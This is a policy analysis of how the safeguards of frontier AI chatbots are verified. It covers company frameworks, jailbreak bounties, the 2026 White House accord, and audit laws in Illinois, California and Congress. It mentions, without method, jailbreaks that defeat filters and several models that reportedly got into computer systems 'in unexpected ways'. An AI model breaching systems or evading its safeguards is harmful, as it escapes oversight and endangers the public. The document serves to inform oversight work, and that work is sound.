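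CSIS concludes from this that the strictest state bills have failed, such as California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, while bills that mirror what the companies were already doing have become law. Illinois, which kept its audit requirement, is an exception. Supporters of self-regulation would say that legislators listened to the people who understood the technology, while opponents would say that they listened to the people they were regulating, and both seem to be right.

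Defenders of SB 53 would not call it self-regulation. Ziosi and her co-authors describe it as "trust but verify": companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. They write that acting early risks locking in useless rules while acting late leaves people exposed, and they think disclosure helps because it produces evidence for later laws. But they also write that California still has to strengthen its system of evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. So companies are already being trusted to design their own practices, but much of the system for checking them has yet to be built. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

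These laws are also limited to catastrophes, which both states define as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people. A company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 and have nothing in its framework about the kind of attack a lone shooter is most likely to carry out.

### What the frameworks promise about outside checks

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at the research nonprofit SaferAI went line by line through the twelve frameworks in which companies have published their promises for regulating themselves. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

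Researchers scored each criterion from 0%, meaning the framework does not mention it, to 100%, meaning nobody could do it better. A score of 25% means a partial treatment with few details, and 50% means a decent one with important gaps. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored three areas, a second scored governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

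Anthropic scored highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. The more damaging figure is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing promise on every criterion. Companies can't easily call those promises impractical, since a competitor has already made each of them.

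The marks for outside vetting of safeguards look like this:

| What the framework promises | Scores |
|---|---|
| An outsider verifies that safeguards against misuse are good enough | OpenAI and G42 25%, Anthropic 10% |
| Outsiders vet how the company monitors its safeguards | OpenAI 50%, Anthropic and G42 25%, Google DeepMind 10%, all others 0% |
| Outsiders repeat the company's safeguard tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, all others 10% or less |
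| Outsiders audit or review the company | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, Cohere 25%, four others 10% |
| The company will not interfere with outsiders' findings | All twelve 0% |

Even the few scores above zero in the top row are for optional checks. OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, describe a process for outside verification but don't commit to using it. OpenAI's 50% in the next row is mostly for outside checks on its security against theft of the model. That security doesn't limit what the chatbot tells its users.

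The two high scores for audits are also less reassuring than they seem. G42 makes a real commitment to a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework, which SaferAI helped to write, as the study discloses. Anthropic promises a review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its reviewers could confirm that staff held the right meetings and filed the right reports without learning whether the filters work.

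Outsiders have little to check outcomes against, because no company sets a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

These findings concern what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. OpenAI scored 25% for outside verification of its misuse safeguards, yet it later gave SecureBio more access than its framework required. Anthropic also replaced its framework in February 2026, too late for the study to cover the new one. But Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's practices are better or worse than its documents. This is a problem for self-regulation, because a well-behaved company cannot prove that it deserves the trust it is asking for.

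### Testers and bounties of the company's choosing

Companies voluntarily bring in outsiders to test their safeguards. They hire specialist firms to attack a model before release, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, and they run bug bounties. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration of its classifiers, and paid $55,000 in prizes after four people got through every level. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

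Bounties have a clear advantage over audits because bounty hunters are paid only if they find a problem, whereas auditors are paid either way. Bounties also attract people whom no audit firm would think of hiring, and the company can start fixing a problem the day a hunter reports it.

Self-regulation is weak because the company writes the rules. OpenAI selected the participants for its GPT-5 bounty and had them sign secrecy agreements, so outsiders had to rely on its account of the results. Secrecy is reasonable when the findings are working jailbreaks, but it also hides poor results. The company also decides which flaws count. OpenAI's original 2023 bounty programme excluded jailbreaks, and two years later *Dark LLMs* reported the same exclusion at several providers.

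Much the same applies to hired testers. The company picks the firm, sets the time available, and can choose another firm next year. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's way of allowing independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. The SecureBio episode suggests that it sometimes can, at least when the company wants to hear bad news, but self-regulation provides no remedy when the company doesn't.

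### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

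The accord has four layers, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces almost in full. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They said it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law one day, but committed to them regardless.

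Reactions differed even among people who welcomed it. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's wording, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the five deadlines. The last column below shows what they leave open.

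| Deadline | Each company's commitment | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large it is and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, when the work must end, whether the public may read the result |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How strong the controls must be |
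| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | What the minimum is, and whether it is the same for every company |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | What happens if the company has not complied |

Oddly, each company hires its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply, and it then writes those standards itself. An auditor could use that month to argue for strict standards, but a company could equally well choose an auditor and then settle on standards it knows it will meet.

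These audits may also have little to do with dangerous answers. The accord mentions biological and chemical threats, but the White House's December statement describes the controls mainly as a way to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". That emphasis is understandable after a year in which several models did so, but an auditor who followed it could spend the whole engagement on runaway agents without trying any jailbreaks.

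Two people in the auditing business have complained that no rule specifies who may do the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN asks for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly so that cheap and careless auditors don't undercut the careful ones. Both work for established firms that would benefit from strict entry requirements, and a note on Desai's piece discloses that her firm sells these audits. Even so, they are right about the gap. If any firm can call itself an AI auditor, a company in a hurry can hire the least demanding one and still meet the 31 December deadline.

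Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is hard to dispute, although supporters of self-regulation would reply that companies are meant to have that freedom.

In 2023 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies had already promised the White House that independent experts would do part of their security testing. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of those pledges also called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The 2026 accord improves on this by including dates and a role for the board, but more than three years after the pledges, it is still not settled who will do the audits.

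### A FINRA for artificial intelligence

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious version in a July 2026 essay. He called for a US-led standards body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Hassabis's essay prompted those talks, which began before the September alarm over AI safety.

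FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join. FINRA inspects its members' books and can fine, suspend or expel them. Members fund it through fees based on their revenue, their number of registered staff and their trades. FINRA also keeps the fines it imposes, with limits on how it may spend them, and receives no tax money.

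This form of self-regulation is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. It also inspects FINRA, hears appeals against its penalties, and can change its rules or remove its officers. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court doubted whether a private body may exercise that much power by itself.

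The appeal of an industry-run body for AI is that it could hire people who know the technology, pay them industry salaries out of members' fees, and change its tests without waiting for Congress. Companies also wouldn't have to trust one another, because they would all have to pass the same test. Without a shared test, a company that delays a release to fix its filters loses ground to rivals that don't.

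However, the comparison with FINRA has two weaknesses. FINRA has around 3,000 member firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. An AI body might have only six sizable members, each paying a large part of the budget, and an inspector would be reluctant to fail one. More importantly, AI has no equivalent of the SEC. Without a law that makes membership compulsory and an agency to supervise the body, a company that disliked its verdict could resign. The companies already have a voluntary group, the Frontier Model Forum, which several of them founded in 2023 to share research and good practice, but it has no power to punish anyone.

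A true AI equivalent of FINRA would need legislation, and Hassabis's proposal would then no longer be self-regulation in the sense that Trump and Sacks seem to favour. Without legislation, it would be another voluntary accord, though with more staff.

FINRA's record also gives some grounds for caution. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage repeatedly without uncovering his fraud. The SEC missed it too, so the case is weak evidence for leaving everything to the government. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside assessments have shown their limits "from the financial industry to aviation". She thinks that testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as agreed measurements and a duty on the company to fix what testers find.

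Executives have proposed other arrangements. Musk suggested that rival companies, including some in China, test one another's models before release. Rivals would be motivated to find faults, but they would also see a competitor's product early. Amodei wants outside evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. OpenAI has gone further and backed a bill in Congress that would require embedded evaluators, so industry leaders no longer all support self-regulation.

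### Can a company take its promise back?

A company that regulates itself can weaken its own commitments, and some have. xAI's draft framework named specific levels of ability that would count as dangerous. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's levels for hacking, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had promised to share its evaluations. Stelling and colleagues found several other cases in which a company had weakened a commitment without a clear justification.

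Some frameworks let a company relax its own safeguards. Under the scored version of Anthropic's framework, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. The rationale, which is correct, is that one company's caution achieves little once the dangerous information is available elsewhere. But such clauses mean that the least careful company can end up setting the standard for the rest.

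Supporters of self-regulation can fairly reply that laws are not permanent either. Two state bills lost their audit requirements within months, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A company that makes a public promise also gives journalists and customers a standard to judge it by.

The better reply is that California's SB 53 already limits the freedom to withdraw. A large developer can still lower its standards, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a developer that breaks its framework without changing it.

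The fines may not deter companies much. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and the maximum fine is less than a millionth of that. Lawyers also do not yet know what counts as a violation. Fining companies only for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, or to make their promises vague. A framework that says the company "may consider" a safeguard is almost impossible to violate, and Stelling and colleagues found plenty of that wording.

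The accord has even weaker backing. In October the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning may well frighten a company that wants government contracts. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and an administration that prefers self-policing might be slow to punish companies for doing it badly.

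A company that wants people to believe its promises could make them harder to take back. For instance, it could sign a contract that allows its auditor to publish any findings except the dangerous details. None of the twelve frameworks offers such a contract. The usual objections to regulation don't apply here, because the contract would not slow repairs or lock in technical rules.

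## The view that the law should require audits by private auditors

None of the twelve companies has offered a contract under which an outsider would examine the company and publish the findings, but a legislature could impose something similar on all of them. Supporters of compulsory audits accept that a company knows its own models best, but they want someone else to judge the result, with a legal right of access to the company's internal information. They prefer a private auditor to a government inspector for that job.

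### Why private auditors, and why deep access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest case for this view. By their definition, an auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and measures its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

Publishing more information would not remove the need for an auditor. A company that explained exactly how its filters decide what to block would help people get around them. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. Much of the other evidence takes expert training to understand. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, as an accountant does with a company's books. Companies already show secrets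 to accountants, possible buyers and the hackers they hire to test their security.

Company staff are also poorly placed to judge their own work. Close-knit teams tend to dismiss their own doubts, and a company that wants to release a model on time has a reason to press its safety team to approve it early. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own product.

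An auditor with several clients might notice patterns that a single company would miss. For example, anyone auditing three or four leading companies would have had a good chance of spotting that the old Reddit jailbreak described in *Dark LLMs* still worked on many of their models.

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and nonprofits to do the audits, while the government sets minimum qualifications, supervises the auditors and punishes negligent ones. Some governments already test models themselves, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most can keep enough specialists or change their methods as fast as the models change. They also want to avoid concentrating power in the government, which already regulates AI companies and enforces the law against them. Financial auditing divides the work in the same way. They blame its failures at Enron and Wirecard on auditors' dependence on a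 few large clients.

There is little evidence that private auditors in particular would do well. Brundage and colleagues' main example of outside testing that led to repairs is the work of UK AISI and CAISI, which are both government bodies. SecureBio's discovery of the weakened refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra is a better example because SecureBio is not a government body, but it was working at OpenAI's invitation. Some of the paper's 48 authors also work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and more auditing could mean more work for them.

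The argument for requiring audits by law is that audits cost money, so a careful company that pays for them may fall behind a careless rival that doesn't, while the public stays exposed to the careless one. Brundage and colleagues want wide participation for that reason, but their eight recommended next steps do not include a general duty on frontier developers to undergo audits. They recommend that governments demand audits from the AI companies they buy from, clarify what insurers may exclude, and create a body to audit the auditors.

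### Auditing the whole company

An auditor can be right about a product and still mislead people about the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

A company may offer many versions of its models, and an auditor who tests only the best-known one can miss a riskier one. This would have happened at Northmere if the auditor had tested only the company's own app and not the homework-help product. Settings also change after the auditor leaves. The company might relax a filter or switch on web search without changing the model, and either step could make dangerous answers easier to get. Safeguards that work in one conversation may fail across several, for instance when a user splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking pieces. A company with excellent filters may also guard its model badly, and a thief who copied the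 weights could run the model without the filters.

They therefore want auditors to examine all of a company's models and products, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A review once or twice a year is enough for things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. A new model or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and software should continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as filter settings. Their plan mostly doesn't cover open-weight models.

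### Four levels of assurance

Audits can vary greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor accepted without checking. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their view in January 2026.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
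| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system through the interface that software developers use, trying several versions with the filters on and off. The company also provides an organisation chart, some written assurances and a few interviews, most of which the auditor takes on trust. This work can show that a filter fails, or that the model will explain how to make an illegal drug once the filter is off, but it will not reveal that staff ignore the written procedures. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, but concede that work at this level would not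 qualify as an audit by the standards of some other industries.

An AAL-2 auditor stays for months and relies mainly on first-hand evidence. The company provides samples of its logs and records of past incidents and release decisions, and lets the auditor remove any safeguard to see what difference it makes. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff from several departments, and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers use. This should expose sloppy work and test results chosen because they looked good. Much of what Northmere's auditor did belongs at this level. A company that consistently hid things could still go undetected, because the auditor assumes the samples are typical.

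AAL-3 auditors can examine any system, so they don't have to rely on samples. They can also read internal messages about safety and interview anyone relevant, and they review big decisions as the company makes them. Their certificate weakens automatically when something important changes. They could catch most concealment. At this level, someone other than the company must pay them.

At AAL-4, the auditors allow for the possibility that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites at short notice, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envisage AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, but they considered it infeasible when they wrote.

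They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. For dangerous answers, that seems about right. The two highest levels are mainly for finding problems such as secret training runs, and would matter here mostly if a company were secretly supplying someone with a version that had no safeguards. A skilled tester can find out whether a public chatbot explains nerve agents by asking it, but an AAL-2 auditor could check whether the company repairs jailbreaks promptly and investigates suspicious accounts, which asking won't show. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

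### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois was the first American state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to the same developers as the California and New York laws. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

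The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. Under that section, the company must publish a framework, follow it, publish a report with each new model, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company published and any other materials that are reasonably necessary. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may forbid note-taking.

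The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material lapses and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit or breaking the framework, and up to $3 million for each later one.

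Stelling and colleagues complained that outsiders cannot tell whether a company does what its framework promises. The Illinois audit addresses this problem directly. If Northmere were covered by the act and had put its one-month repair promise in its framework, an auditor who thought the 47-day repair was a material lapse would have to report it.

The weakness is that the auditor mostly checks whether the company keeps its own promises. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as cybersecurity and incident response, but sets no minimum for any of them, so a company that promises little can comply easily. Northmere's auditor would have no clear reason to test the homework product unless the company's framework covered products that partners sell.

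The act also gives the auditor a right to "materials", which may not include the model itself. An auditor who read the word narrowly could finish the audit without asking the chatbot any questions, and would then learn less about the safeguards than an AAL-1 auditor learns in three weeks. A yearly report is also a slow way to track jailbreaks, and many current chatbots will probably be obsolete before the first Illinois auditor starts work.

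### California regulates the auditors

Another problem is that anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. Governor Newsom of California signed two bills about this on 9 September 2026.

According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the first bill requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits that the law covers. They must avoid ties that would compromise their judgement, and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. These are some of the rules that Desai and Sullivan wanted. But the signatories of the White House accord promised to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, two years before the register is due.

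The second law creates a higher rank of auditor, the IVO. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency has until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating IVOs. Applicants will propose their own tests and methods, and each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes to its funding. The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework.

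Under an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state commission would have published both minimum standards for complying with California law and tougher safety standards. The final law has no such commission and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. As a result, the law, like most of the existing standards, sets no minimum strength for safeguards.

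Some companies may volunteer for audits anyway, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. Illinois auditors may also want the California designation as proof of their competence.

Virginia has done less than either state, since its SB 384 only provides for a study.

### The bills in Congress

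Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require large developers to retain an IVO licensed by CAISI to audit them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The IVOs would reportedly have to report every six months. Many observers expected the draft to fail because of opposition from parts of the industry and from members of Congress, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

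On 23 July the pair introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Four more members, two from each party, joined them as sponsors. The bill was still far from becoming law in September. The House had sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

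The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit, much like the Illinois one, for developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The main difference is that a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not pass the audit with a framework that promised almost nothing. The biggest developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess them continuously.

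The IVO would have to decide whether the company's precautions are adequate, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. To get a licence, the IVO would submit its tests and methods and a plan for keeping them current. It would lose the licence if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned about the fault and the developer had failed to act. Putting the techniques in the IVO's plan instead of the law is a good answer to the complaint that laws lock in today's techniques.

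The test of adequacy is less satisfactory. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Northmere's model, including the homework product, added an estimated 0.088 successful attacks a year, or about one every 11 years. Someone would have to weigh that risk against the chatbot's value to all its users, and the bill contains no number or method for doing so. Two honest IVOs could disagree on the same evidence, and Northmere would choose which one to hire.

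An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, with renewals. The bill's fines are also much heavier than those in Illinois, at up to $1 million a day, so a company that went a year without its audit could owe $365 million.

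| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Law, with IVO rules due by 2028 and register by 2029 | Bill, sent to House committees in July 2026 | Same bill |
| Who is audited | Developers with a model above 10^26 calculations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Nobody has to be | Developers with a model above 10^26 calculations, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years | Developers with a model above 10^26 calculations, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over three years |
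| How often | Yearly | No set interval | Yearly | Continuously |
| By whom | Competent third party | Registered auditor, who may also be a state-designated IVO | Competent third party | Federally licensed IVO |
| Against what | The act's duties, including the company's own framework | State law, or the IVO's own methods | The company's framework, which must meet federal minimums | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
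| Who sees the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | The audited company | The public, federal officials and participating state attorneys general, with redactions | Federal officials and participating state attorneys general |
| Maximum fine for the developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

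Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that, under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence and the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order the block first and defend it in court later. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill the weaker of the two. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, and the company has promised to rewrite that wording.

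### Would an audit cover instructions for one bomb?

Neither the Illinois audit nor the audits in the FRONTIER Act would normally cover a failure such as a chatbot explaining to one person how to build a bomb from ordinary explosives.

Both texts concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Because the definition covers risks as well as past disasters, an auditor could examine the safeguards against nerve-agent questions before anyone had made a nerve agent with the model's help. A single bomb can also cause enough harm to meet the definition, as the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 did.

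The definitions in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act exclude help with an ordinary bomb, even one that could kill hundreds of people, because they list only certain weapons. Illinois's definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons. Otherwise, both definitions cover only models that escape human control, or that commit cyberattacks or serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight, and a chatbot answering a question does neither. The four attack plans that GAO's staff obtained in 2026 also fall outside both definitions, since they involved bombs, firearms and a drone.

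Both texts also exclude information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, which probably includes a lot of bomb-making information. This version of the uplift test closes the loophole in NIST's guidance that lets each company point to its rivals' models, because Illinois and the FRONTIER Act count only sources other than foundation models, the broadly trained models behind chatbots. But the FRONTIER Act may reopen the loophole elsewhere, because it covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and a company could argue that a rival's chatbot makes it available.

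Legislators have decent reasons for leaving bombs out of the audits. An epidemic could kill far more people than a bomb, and expert help with a pathogen is harder to find elsewhere, so a chatbot could add more. A narrow audit is also cheaper, and a narrow bill is easier to pass. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". That is a good reason to exempt small companies, but not to leave out bombs, since the chatbots that gave GAO its plans all come from large companies.

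An audit limited to catastrophes might still improve other answers. The same staff may handle every kind of jailbreak report, so an auditor who found a disorganized repair log would probably have found a problem that affects bomb questions too. But this benefit is unreliable, because safeguards can be strong in one subject and weak in another. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5's safeguards were better than its predecessor's in biology but not in explosives. So a company could do well in an audit focused on biology while its chatbot still gave out bomb instructions.

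A company could probably make the Illinois audit cover answers about bombs by addressing them in its framework, since it must comply with that framework. But it could then be fined for breaking a commitment the law didn't require, so few companies are likely to do this. California's SB 813 has no threshold of deaths or damage, and an IVO under that bill could assess a chatbot's answers about bombs if a company asked it to.

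Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover more. Their list of misuse includes violent and criminal activity, with no minimum number of victims, and they want auditors to check companies against their own safety policies. Legislators could adopt this approach without writing a new list of weapons. AI companies' rules for users generally forbid help with weapons of any size, and the UK AI Security Institute already suggests turning such rules into requirements for safeguards. The law could require auditors to check whether a company's safeguards enforce its rules.

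States may lose the chance to require such audits. The FRONTIER Act would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarises as "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting". If "catastrophic-risk" applies to the whole phrase, a state could still order audits of how chatbots answer questions about ordinary bombs. But if it applies only to "transparency", states could not add any new audit duties for frontier developers, and the main compulsory audits left would be federal ones that do not cover ordinary bombs.

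## The view that government bodies should do the testing

Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the company being audited hires the auditor. Supporters of government testing want public employees to do this work instead, at least for weapons-related risks. Britain and the United States already have government bodies that test models before release, and the European Union has one that can demand access to models.

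### Why a government might do it better

Anyone who grades a chatbot's answers about nuclear weapons has to know the correct answers, and many of those are state secrets. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even when someone outside the government works them out. An ordinary audit firm would therefore have trouble even compiling the correct answers to grade against.

Anthropic sought help from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. The agency's specialists tested Claude in a classified setting and gave the company a list of warning signs to look for in conversations about nuclear matters. A private auditor would have struggled to supply that list. Anthropic used it to build a filter, which it described in August 2025. In a trial on artificial questions, the filter caught about 95% of those about weapons and flagged none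 of the harmless ones.

CAISI can call on similar people. It leads TRAINS, a task force that includes specialists from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The argument from secrecy is weaker for biology, where scientists publish much of the dangerous knowledge in journals and a private organisation such as SecureBio can write good tests.

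A public tester also has no client to please. Northmere's auditor wants Northmere to hire it again next year, whereas a civil servant earns the same salary whether Northmere passes or fails. But governments have their own interests, since they buy AI and want their own country's companies to succeed. In February 2026, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Those safeguards have little to do with poison recipes, but the dispute shows that a government can want weaker safeguards than the company does.

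The last argument is that government bodies can act on dangerous results in ways that private auditors cannot. Suppose a test shows that a chatbot correctly explains a step in making a pathogen, and experts had believed only a few laboratories knew that step. The finding itself would be dangerous, so a private auditor could not publish it and might not even be allowed to know that the chatbot's explanation was correct. A government body could pass the finding to the officials who watch for suspicious purchases of laboratory equipment, and warn allied governments. The drawback is that the public cannot check whether a secret test was done carefully.

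### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the first international summit on AI safety. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. It can work with the government's defence laboratory on weapons.

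The institute informs ministers about what models can do and tells companies about weaknesses, but it is not a regulator and does not certify any model as safe. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which suggests that the institute has about $80 million a year.

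Companies give the institute their models voluntarily. Leading developers agreed at the 2023 summit that governments should help test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet let the institute do so. Access then improved, and by late 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 leading models.

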